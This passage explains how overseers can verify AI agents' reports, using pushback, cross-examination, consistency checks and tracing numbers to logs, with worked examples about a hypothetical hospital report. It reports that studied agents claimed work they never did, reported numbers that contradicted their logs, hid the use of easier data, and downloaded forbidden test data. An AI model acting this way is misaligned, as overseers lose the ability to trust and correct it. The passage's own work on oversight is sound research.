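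Small models can give up correct answers easily. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), researchers pushed back on the answers of one model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The models replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but corrected a wrong first answer in only 12.5% and 14.0%.

These figures show that a model's second answer needs checking as much as its first. They don't provide a likelihood ratio for recantation, because a model can recant a wrong answer without correcting it, either by giving another wrong answer or by giving none.

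Larger models in the same families do better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared how often pushback made eight models abandon correct answers with how often it led them to fix wrong ones. The ratio of the first rate to the second fell as the models grew, and the rates were equal at seven to eight billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

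Even if pushback spoiled true claims and repaired false ones at the same rate, accepting every change would make a mostly accurate report less accurate. At a rate of 10%, an overseer who did this with the hospital's report would lose 19 true claims and correct one false one.

*Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven frontier models with counterarguments and found large differences in how often they dropped initially correct answers, even between models of similar accuracy. Attributing the counterargument to the model itself reliably made it more likely to change its answer. Whether a model changed its answer depended more on which model was challenged than on which model had written the counterargument.

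Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of the user's words from a model's ordinary tendency to change its answer. They replayed the same conversations to eleven frontier models with and without a single line of pushback, for a total of about 760,000 replays. Most of the analysis used 240 short moral scenarios, so it measured changed answers, not errors. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without the pushback. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the increase was only 4.7 points. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 was more affected by the mild dispute, with an increase of 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion. Neither kind of pushback made Anthropic's Opus 5 change its answer more often.

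The effects were nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's own repeated answers were divided than on questions where they always agreed. This suggests that some recantations reflect real uncertainty, which an overseer could also detect by repeating or rewording the question without challenging the answer. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked its calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written working. An overseer who saw only that each model had changed its answer could not tell which one had corrected itself.

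Human witnesses can respond to pressure in a similar way. In *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) found that young children changed correct answers as well as wrong ones when cross-examined about an event they had experienced. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found that adult witnesses also changed correct answers under cross-examination.

### How much a recantation is worth

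Suppose the overseer asks about each of the 200 claims in the hospital report, and the agent recants 70% of the false claims and 12% of the true ones. These rates are invented for illustration, and no experiment described above measured both of them for claims in a report. The likelihood ratio of a recantation is 70 ÷ 12, or about 5.8, and the expected counts are:

| | Recanted | Upheld | Total |
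|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| True claims | 23 | 167 | 190 |
| Chance that a claim is false | about 23% | about 2% | 5% |

A recanted claim is far more likely to be false than a randomly chosen one, but about three in four recanted claims are still true. Deleting all 30 would remove 23 true claims along with 7 false ones, so it is better to check them in full. If questioning the model again takes as much time as 10 full checks, an overseer with time for 30 checks would have 20 left. Used on the recanted claims, those 20 would find between four and five errors on average, compared with 1.5 from 30 random checks.

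This advantage depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the agent recanted 40% of the true claims, close to the rate at which the small models gave up correct answers, it would recant 83 claims in total, 7 of them false. Fully checking 20 of those 83 would find about 1.7 errors, so the questioning would hardly have been worth the time.

An overseer can roughly estimate how often an agent withdraws true claims by asking it about claims already known to be true. If the agent withdraws 8 out of 20, its other recantations are weak evidence of error. The known claims should resemble the rest, because an agent may defend a simple date more firmly than a result from a complicated test.

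### How to word the question

The wording should not reveal which answer the overseer expects. "I think the 4.2 is wrong" states an opinion that the agent may adopt. "Are you sure?" is not neutral either. In the study of two small models, it made the Qwen model abandon correct answers more often than appeals to authority or emotion did, while emotional appeals had the strongest effect on the Llama model. Huang and Zhang also found that different wordings affect different models, so an overseer can't assume that a phrase that is safe with one model is safe with another. Asking the same question about every claim at least prevents the agent from inferring which ones the overseer doubts.

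Even a neutral question may produce a biased answer if the model's original answer is still in the conversation. Without pushback, the models in the same study changed their answers less often than if they had answered afresh each time. A written justification made them even less likely to change an answer. In arithmetic, a written derivation could keep them from changing a wrong answer as well as a right one. A model that upholds a claim may therefore be relying only on its earlier text.

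The best questions have answers that the overseer can check elsewhere. Asking the agent which run produced the 4.2 it reported doesn't suggest that the number is wrong, and the overseer can open that run's output file whatever the agent answers. If the agent withdraws the 4.2 and offers 5.1, the overseer should ask the same question about the new number.

The agent must not be the only source of evidence about its own work. The lawyers in *Mata* did obtain texts of the decisions, but from ChatGPT, which had invented the cases. The hospital's agent could likewise make up a plausible extract from an output file, so the overseer should open the original.

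## Testing claims by asking the same thing in several ways

A model usually gives compatible answers to different questions about a fact it has learned, but often contradicts itself about one it has invented. Language models generate words partly at random, and where training has not made one answer much more likely than the rest, a second attempt may well produce a different one. An overseer can therefore look for false claims by comparing a model's answers, without knowing which answer is right. A program can ask the questions and compare the replies, so the overseer can spend their time on the claims it flags.

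### Cross-examination by a second model

The examiner that questions a model's claim in *LM vs LM* can be the same model under different instructions. One of the published examples starts from the false claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage:

1. The examiner receives the claim and writes several questions, such as who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage.
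2. The first model answers them. It names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family.
3. The examiner reads the answers and asks any follow-up questions, for at most five turns. Here it asks about Hymenaeus's role, and the model again describes him as the god of marriage.
4. The examiner gives a verdict, in this case that the claim is incorrect. If it reaches no clear verdict, the method counts the claim as rejected.

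The first model faces questions but no pushback, so the method should cause fewer false recantations than a direct challenge does.

The scores come from the ChatGPT of 2023 and its contemporaries, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In the most effective version, the researchers examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two examinations went against it. With ChatGPT as both examiner and examinee, this caught between 76% and 84% of the false claims on four sets of factual questions. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, they caught between 18% and 36%.

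Most of the rejected claims were false, but that share depends on how many of the claims tested were false to begin with. On PopQA, one of the four sets, ChatGPT got more than half of the questions wrong. The published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 15% there, with a false claim about 5.6 times as likely to be rejected as a true one (the likelihood ratio). At that ratio, a rejected claim in the hospital report, where 5% of the claims are false, would have a 23% chance of being false. On LAMA, an easier set, the false alarm rate was about 3%, and the same calculation gives nearly 60%.

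The method did even better on false claims that the researchers had told ChatGPT to make up, rejecting 87% to 99% of them. ChatGPT often had a correct answer available in these cases, and its instructions were to answer questions about the claim, not to defend it. An agent trying to hide something might be more careful to keep its answers consistent.

The examiner is most likely to miss a false claim when the model's other answers are wrong too. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and answered eight again when the examiner asked how many it has. The researchers read 96 examinations closely and found that, in about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the model had given at least one wrong answer during questioning.

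### Other ways to vary the question

The simplest check repeats the same question and varies only the random choices in sampling. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used method described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), samples several outputs and measures how far they contradict each other. This works better than judging by a single answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested several low-compute warning signs on a small on-device Apple model. Confident wrong answers looked almost exactly like right ones, but a check with five samples detected errors better than the model's stated confidence or the length of its answer.

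Repeated answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping the answers before measuring how much they vary. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where, in the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. An example in Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* has four answers to the question of where the Eiffel Tower is. Three of them say Paris in different words and one says Rome. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of about 0.56 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all four answers meant the same thing and about 1.39 if they all meant different things.

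Researchers usually grade such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten answers to each question, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that didn't account for meaning.

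To check a longer text, a program splits it into single claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. The model answers each question three times, and the program measures the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. The method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

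Another method, from *InterrogateLLM* (2024), gives the model its own answer, asks it several times to reconstruct the question, and compares the results with the original. If the model made up the answer, the reconstructed questions tend to vary.

An overseer can also ask about a detail that the report does not mention. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues borrowed this approach from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They asked a model in three separate sessions who wrote a cited paper, rather than whether it existed, and measured how far the answers overlapped. In one example, a model repeatedly confirmed that a survey of communication complexity existed but gave two lists of authors with no name in common. GPT-4 often contradicted itself about who wrote invented references and often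 correctly recalled who wrote real ones. The lawyer in *Mata* could have asked ChatGPT in separate sessions which judge had decided *Varghese*, and different names would have been a warning.

### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing answers cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning.

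In the Qwen and Llama model families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on inconsistent and self-consistent errors. The first used the probability that the model had assigned to the words of its answer, the second asked the model whether the answer was true, the third measured semantic entropy, and the fourth was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. All four did worse on self-consistent errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing because correct answers sometimes vary a little, while self-consistent errors by definition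 do not. The trained classifier did best on self-consistent errors, at 0.75 to 0.86 when its training questions came from the same dataset as the test. But it needs access to the model's internal activity, which overseers who use a commercial system usually lack.

Studies from 2026 have found the same weakness. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) drew three answers to each of several hundred trivia questions from four models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the Qwen or Llama model got all three wrong, at least two of the answers matched 59% to 77% of the time. For example, when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" three times, although he plays football.

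Disagreement between the answers barely distinguished these repeated errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.34 to 0.55), but it worked much better for errors that varied (0.80 to 0.96). Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. The gap was smaller but remained when they measured variation in other ways.

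Larger models have the same problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, it was still wrong 48% of the time, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right. In a much smaller check on 48 of these questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where it agreed as strongly. Error rates would be much lower on ordinary questions, but a consistent answer is not enough to settle a hard one.

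Step-by-step reasoning may make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, for both models and on all five sets of problems. For the larger model on one set of math problems, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so an overseer would have fewer to find, but a larger share of them would be the kind that asking again would not reveal.

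A model's overall consistency is also a poor reason to trust its answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with similar scores on medical knowledge tests, the more self-consistent ones were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

### A limit on what repetition can find

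Suppose a share s of a model's errors are self-consistent, and a program flags a claim whenever a repeated answer contradicts it. The program will never flag the self-consistent errors, so its detection rate cannot exceed 1 − s, however often it asks. If each of the other errors draws a different answer with probability d on each repeat, the chance that at least one of k repeats differs is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ. The expected detection rate is therefore

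(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − d)ᵏ)

Suppose 4 of the 10 errors in the hospital report are self-consistent (s = 0.4) and the rest deviate half the time (d = 0.5). Five repeats would catch 10 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 5.8 errors, and no number of repeats would catch more than 6.

False alarms have no such limit. If each repeat has a 2% chance of contradicting a true claim, the program flags more true claims every time it asks again:

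| Repeats | False claims flagged (of 10) | True claims flagged (of 190) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 34.8 | 3.3 |

After five repeats, the program has flagged about 24 claims, and an overseer with time for 30 full checks can check them all. After ten repeats, it has flagged about 41, and checking 30 of those would find about 4.4 errors on average, fewer than after five repeats. Ranking claims by how much their answers vary, as semantic entropy does, should waste less of the overseer's time than flagging every claim that gets even one odd answer.

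The value of s depends on how the program presents the question, because some errors recur when a question is repeated exactly but not when its form changes. Ding reordered the options in 48 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for only 35%. So some of the agreement in the original runs came from the models' tendency to choose options in certain positions.

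Changing the formal language can also help. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into precise formal descriptions. Two wrong descriptions in the same formal language agreed 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When they were in deliberately different languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

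Rewording a question is least effective at exposing widespread misconceptions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular myths, persisted across different phrasings of the question. On a medical test, a much larger share of the errors appeared with some phrasings but not others.

### How much a different model adds

A second model can expose a self-consistent error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. If it repeats a share q of the first model's self-consistent errors, the limit on the detection rate rises from 1 − s to 1 − sq.

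Estimates of the overlap vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model had made a self-consistent one. At that rate, the limit for the hospital report would rise from 6 errors to about 9.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. If the second model also got all four claims with self-consistent errors wrong, and matched the first model's errors at that rate, the limit would be only 7.6.

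Part of the difference comes from the question format. A multiple-choice question with four options leaves only three ways to be wrong, while Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted only errors that the second model also repeated every time. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An overseer who pairs leading models from two companies may therefore get less independence than expected.

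Extra answers can add little information when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of r, then n answers carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. For answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.91, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1.

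Adding other models has brought modest gains in practice. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) asked several models reworded versions of a question. A judge model then compared each sentence of the original response with every new answer and marked the sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. The researchers tested the method on 847 responses in which people had marked the errors, and scored it by F1, the measure used in the experiment on hidden objectives.

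The method scored 49.2 out of 100 on individual sentences, 39% higher than the 35.4 for asking GPT-4 to judge each sentence directly. Most of that gain came from repeated sampling, since SelfCheckGPT, which also uses it, scored 46.8. When Goel and colleagues drew all the samples from a single model, their method still scored 48.5. It detected 53% of the false sentences, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of the true ones, so it flagged false sentences about four times as often as true ones. GPT-4's direct judgments flagged false sentences about eight times as often as true ones but found only 24% of the false sentences.

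A second model can also help check an answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable a second model rated the first model's answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73 for identifying wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be more capable on this test, where models of similar size from different families could expose each other's confident errors. On open trivia questions, a stronger second model helped more.

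### Why true claims draw inconsistent answers

Answers can contradict each other even when the original claim is true. In about 45% of the sampled cases where the examiner in *LM vs LM* wrongly rejected a true claim, the model had answered one of the examiner's side questions incorrectly. The examiner also failed to reach a clear verdict in 9% to 15% of all examinations, and the method treated those claims as false.

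The comparison can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that correctly said the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on October 1, 1998. Some of the repeated answers gave the full date and others only the year. The program put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high and the program flagged a true answer as a likely invention.

Vague questions produce similar false alarms. If a program asks the hospital's agent for "the error of Program B", the agent might give the average for the whole test period in one answer and the average for weekends in another, and both could be right. This is less likely if the question names the measure and the dates.

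These methods suit claims that a model can learn about from its training data, such as whether a published clinical trial exists. The 4.2 isn't in that data because it came from the agent's own test. If the report is still in the conversation, the agent can copy the 4.2 from it every time, and the answers will agree whether or not the number is right. In a new conversation without the files, the agent would have to guess, so even a correct 4.2 would look invented. Repeating the question about the 4.2 is informative only if the agent rereads the output files each time.

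## Tracing claims to the record of how the work was done

An overseer who doubts the 4.2 in the hospital report can check the logs, code and result files from the agent's test runs instead of asking the agent. The number in a result file saved during the test is the same whoever opens it, while a model may change its answer when someone pushes back or rewords the question.

Tracing a claim requires a far more detailed disclosure than "written with AI", because someone has to hand over the record of how the work was done. It also requires specific questions, since a folder of thousands of files doesn't show which of the report's 200 claims are wrong. To check the 4.2 figure, the overseer might ask which file contains it, whether that file records a test of Program B, whether the figure is the average error or the error for a single week, and whether the test covered the dates given in the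 report.

### How well agents' papers match their records

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed the research directions and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents also received rules of conduct in advance, including that every number in a paper must trace to a log entry. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 papers four times, with access to the code and logs.

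Only 21 papers passed the integrity check, and none of them met all the scientists' other conditions. The most common integrity failures were claiming work that the agent had never done, describing something different from the code, and reporting numbers that contradicted the logs.

A paper failed the check if it missed a single integrity criterion. The number of passes also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers against the same criteria, it passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents and had written 11 of the 21 passing papers, so it may have favored its own work. However, Opus 5.5 also found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's models.

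Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that papers failed criteria comparing the paper with the code 52% of the time, and criteria about whether numbers could be traced 38% of the time. The papers failed criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code, about 1% of the time. Typical failures were claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Someone with only the paper could not notice either discrepancy, but someone with the logs could find it quickly by asking how many rounds or repetitions there had been.

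### Real numbers in the wrong place

To find out where unsupported numbers come from, the researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were supported by the files, 47 were misattributed, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample over-represented numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers found that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed, as mentioned earlier.

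One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline, the simpler method that the new one was supposed to improve on. Another reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Other papers presented a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as an average over several. The six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented either, because an agent could have calculated a value while writing and never saved it.

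Misattribution defeats the simplest automated check, which is to search the files for the reported value. Such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the researchers' samples. An agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the researchers searched for values they had deliberately made wrong, about 88% still matched an entry.

### Matching a number to its source

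Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model:

1. It takes a number from the paper and finds every entry in the result files that rounds to it. It ignores the paper itself, the agent's notes and the code, because repeating a number there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
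2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label each matching entry, such as a column heading or file name. The more words they share, the higher the entry's context score.
3. It repeats the first two steps with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different values placed in the same sentence. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence.

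The context score is

score = shared ÷ √(total × claim)

where "shared" is the number of words that appear in both contexts, "total" is the number of different words in the two contexts together, and "claim" is the number of words in the paper's context. The score is 1 if the two sets of words are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Dividing by the total lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with almost any sentence. The checker certifies a number if its best entry scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

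In one of the papers, a quantity called half-chain entropy rose "to 0.8749 bits". Two entries rounded to this value, and the better match, 0.87487, was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. None of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the checker certified the number. The best match for the 0.1000 described earlier scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker did not certify it. The human annotators agreed in both cases.

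The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. Adding the context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were really supported from 77% to 92%. The decoys did not raise that share further, but they made the checker much less likely to certify a number that an agent had made up. The checker would have certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong values without the decoys, compared with 1.3% when they were used.

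The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators judged 78 of those 85 (92%) to be supported. After correction for the sampling, it certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a paper.

A certified number can still be attributed to the wrong result if two results have similar labels. In the hospital report, a sentence about Program B's average error shares most of its words with a file entry for Program A's average error. The score could therefore exceed 0.12 even if the agent had confused the two programs. The checker shows which entry it matched, so the overseer can inspect it before relying on an important number.

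### Why an unverified number may still be right

Most of the numbers the checker did not certify were supported (72% in the sample the researchers used for development and 57% in a separate sample they drew afterward). Treating "not verified" as "false" would therefore reject more supported numbers than unsupported ones.

The researchers examined 37 supported numbers that the checker had missed. In 18 cases, a different entry outscored the correct one, most often a log line or an entry with a generic label. In 13, the correct entry scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and only some of its words were about the one being checked. In the other 6, the decoys matched equally well because the file contained a dense grid of similar results. These causes depend on how the agent labeled its files and wrote its sentences, not on whether the number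 is right.

In the later sample, the published results imply that the checker failed to certify about 96% of unsupported numbers and 66% of supported ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Certification is better evidence than a failure to certify, because the checker certified supported numbers about ten times as often as unsupported ones.

Suppose all 200 claims in the hospital report were numbers of this kind and the same rates applied. The checker would certify about 65 true claims and probably no false ones. The overseer could then spend the 30 full checks on the remaining 135 claims and find about 2.1 errors on average instead of 1.5. The improvement is modest, but the program takes almost none of the overseer's time.

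A language model that sees the same evidence can flag errors more selectively. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each number's context and the three best-matching entries, and asked whether the number was traceable. It accepted about 95% of the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker, so its approval is weaker evidence that a number is supported. It rejected the other 34 unsupported numbers, or 64%, and only about 5% of the supported ones, which gives a rejection a likelihood ratio of roughly 13.

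At those rates, the model would flag about 6 of the hospital report's 10 false claims and 10 of its 190 true ones, and the overseer would have time to check all the flagged claims. The rates come from a sample with an unusually large share of easily traced numbers, so the model would probably do worse on an ordinary report. The researchers recommend using the checker to certify what it can and the model to sort the remaining claims for human review.

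Tracing only the most prominent numbers can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra graded papers on about 2.4 traceability criteria each, mostly covering headline results, and Opus 5.5 did nearly as well on these as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the checker, which examined every number with at least two significant digits, certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The researchers read 14 of Opus 5.5's uncertified numbers and found that some were supported, while others appeared in no file and had apparently been calculated during writing. They suggest that Opus 5.5 reports headline numbers accurately but leaves much of the rest hard to trace, though they haven't confirmed this with a larger sample.

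### An auditing agent with the full trace

The checker handles only numbers, but many false claims are about methods or conclusions. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with auditing agents that can examine any kind of claim. The system saves a checkpoint for every task that its main agent hands to another agent. Each checkpoint contains the agents' conversations, intermediate results, settings and a readable summary. The system also keeps every version of the code, so an auditor can see how it looked at any step. In the experiments, the auditing agents could search and read these files but not change them.

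In one experiment, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars (stars whose brightness changes) and altered 25 to make the results look better, for example by raising a number, removing a caveat, or describing a validation that never happened. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

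The auditor scored an F1 of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. Calling every claim misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so without the trace the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims. The report alone contained little evidence of the alterations, because an inflated accuracy figure can look as plausible as the real one.

Half of the claims in this experiment were false, compared with 5% in the hospital example. Suppose the auditor caught 96.5% of the altered claims and 96.5% of its flags were correct. Its false alarm rate would then be 3.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 28. In the hospital report, it would flag nearly all 10 false claims and about 7 true ones, so only about three in five flags would be correct. The overseer would still have more than enough time to check all 17 in full.

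Real errors may also be harder to detect. The researchers altered claims after the system had reported them, so the trace usually contradicted the altered version. If an agent makes a mistake during the work, the trace and the report may agree and both be wrong.

### What logs and code add to the paper

An earlier study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), found a smaller benefit. It examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write papers without human help. The researchers gave both systems an artificial classification task and randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. With 30% flipped, no sound method should score much above 70%.

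The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The logs and code showed that it had used only part of the data or created an easier dataset, which its papers did not always mention. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. In one of them, its logs included the explanation that a synthetic dataset would make prototyping faster, but the paper left this out. A reader with only the paper and no knowledge of the flipped labels would have had no reason to doubt the results.

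Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw in the systems' projects. For each kind, they assembled 200 examples, half of them flawed. They gave the model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

With the paper alone, it flagged 47.0% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones, which is barely better than guessing. With the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% and 30.0%. The likelihood ratios, calculated from the published rates, differ by flaw:

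| Flaw | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Using test data in training | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Reporting misleading measures | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Selecting results by their test scores | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| All four | 1.1 | 2.6 |

Access to logs and code helped most with detecting the use of test data in training, which an auditor can often see in the code. It helped least with assessing the choice of datasets, where the auditor has to judge whether a choice suited the research question.

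Even with the logs and code, the ratio was only 2.6, far below the 28 in the DiscoveryAgent calculation. Luo and colleagues used an older model and asked it to judge whole projects for broad problems, while the DiscoveryAgent auditor compared one specific claim at a time with the trace. The experiments differed in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered, but a specific question gives the auditor a clearer idea of what to look for. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), the journal version of the study, again concludes that a paper alone is not enough to detect these problems.

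### Human reviewers with an auditing agent

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an auditing agent helps people find errors. They generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's projects on predicting the effects of protein mutations and inserted 36 errors, excluding any that seemed easy to spot. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review it. All eight received the paper and the code, and four also received the checkpoints and could question an auditing agent.

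The reviewers with the auditing agent found an average of 3.50 inserted errors each. The four reviewers with only the paper and code found one between them, an average of 0.25. Because everyone had the same amount of time, the fourteenfold difference directly measures how many more errors reviewers found in that time with the agent.

Reviewers with the auditing agent also reported more problems, an average of 8.25 each compared with 5.25. Of their 33 findings, 14 matched an inserted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The scoring did not separate the remaining findings into false alarms and real problems that nobody had inserted.

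Each group had only four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The researchers also barred the comparison group from using any AI tools, so the result combines the benefit of the trace with the benefit of an AI assistant. A third group, with an AI assistant but only the paper and code, would have helped separate the two. Even the reviewers with the auditing agent found only about one in ten of the inserted errors in an hour of questioning.

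Reviewers also had to check the auditing agent. In one session, it reported a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then correctly withdrew its objection because the two numbers measured different things.

Auditing agents also found real errors. In the protein project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it had been told to avoid. An auditing agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to that download and identified when it had happened. The researchers could then restore an earlier checkpoint, block access to the data and repeat the later work. In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names. It had treated all genes whose names start with "CD" as one family, although many are unrelated, which undermined the conclusions from that stage.

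### Traces that are hard to search

A complete trace may be of little use if the evidence in it is hard to find. Queen and colleagues repeated the altered-claims experiment with two other systems that had worked on the same star data. Kosmos, an autonomous research system, supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and results. A general coding agent supplied a single folder of logs, code and output with little structure. The same auditing models detected fewer altered claims with either record than with DiscoveryAgent's traces, and the gap was wider for the weaker models. DiscoveryAgent's traces kept their advantage after the researchers accounted for some sets of altered claims being harder than others.

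Auditors missed some errors because the relevant evidence was hard to find or interpret in the traces. In one claim about Kosmos's work, the researchers had raised the share of stars with data in a certain color band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only 3 of 6 auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was spread over several experiments. Auditors also overlooked some inflated scores because the coding agent's summaries mixed results from different versions of its model.

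Size is another obstacle. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not finish running their checker on 33 of the 135 papers, nearly always because the files were too large to store or took too long to process. An overseer searching by hand would give up much sooner.

Agents can make tracing easier while they work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend labeling every result descriptively and having the agent insert numbers into its report directly from the result files. They expect this to prevent most of the misattribution they observed, because the agent would no longer retype values from memory or from the wrong file. In the hospital report, the overseer could answer most of their questions about the 4.2 as soon as they found an entry labeled with the program, the measure and the test dates.

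### Gaps and mistakes in the record

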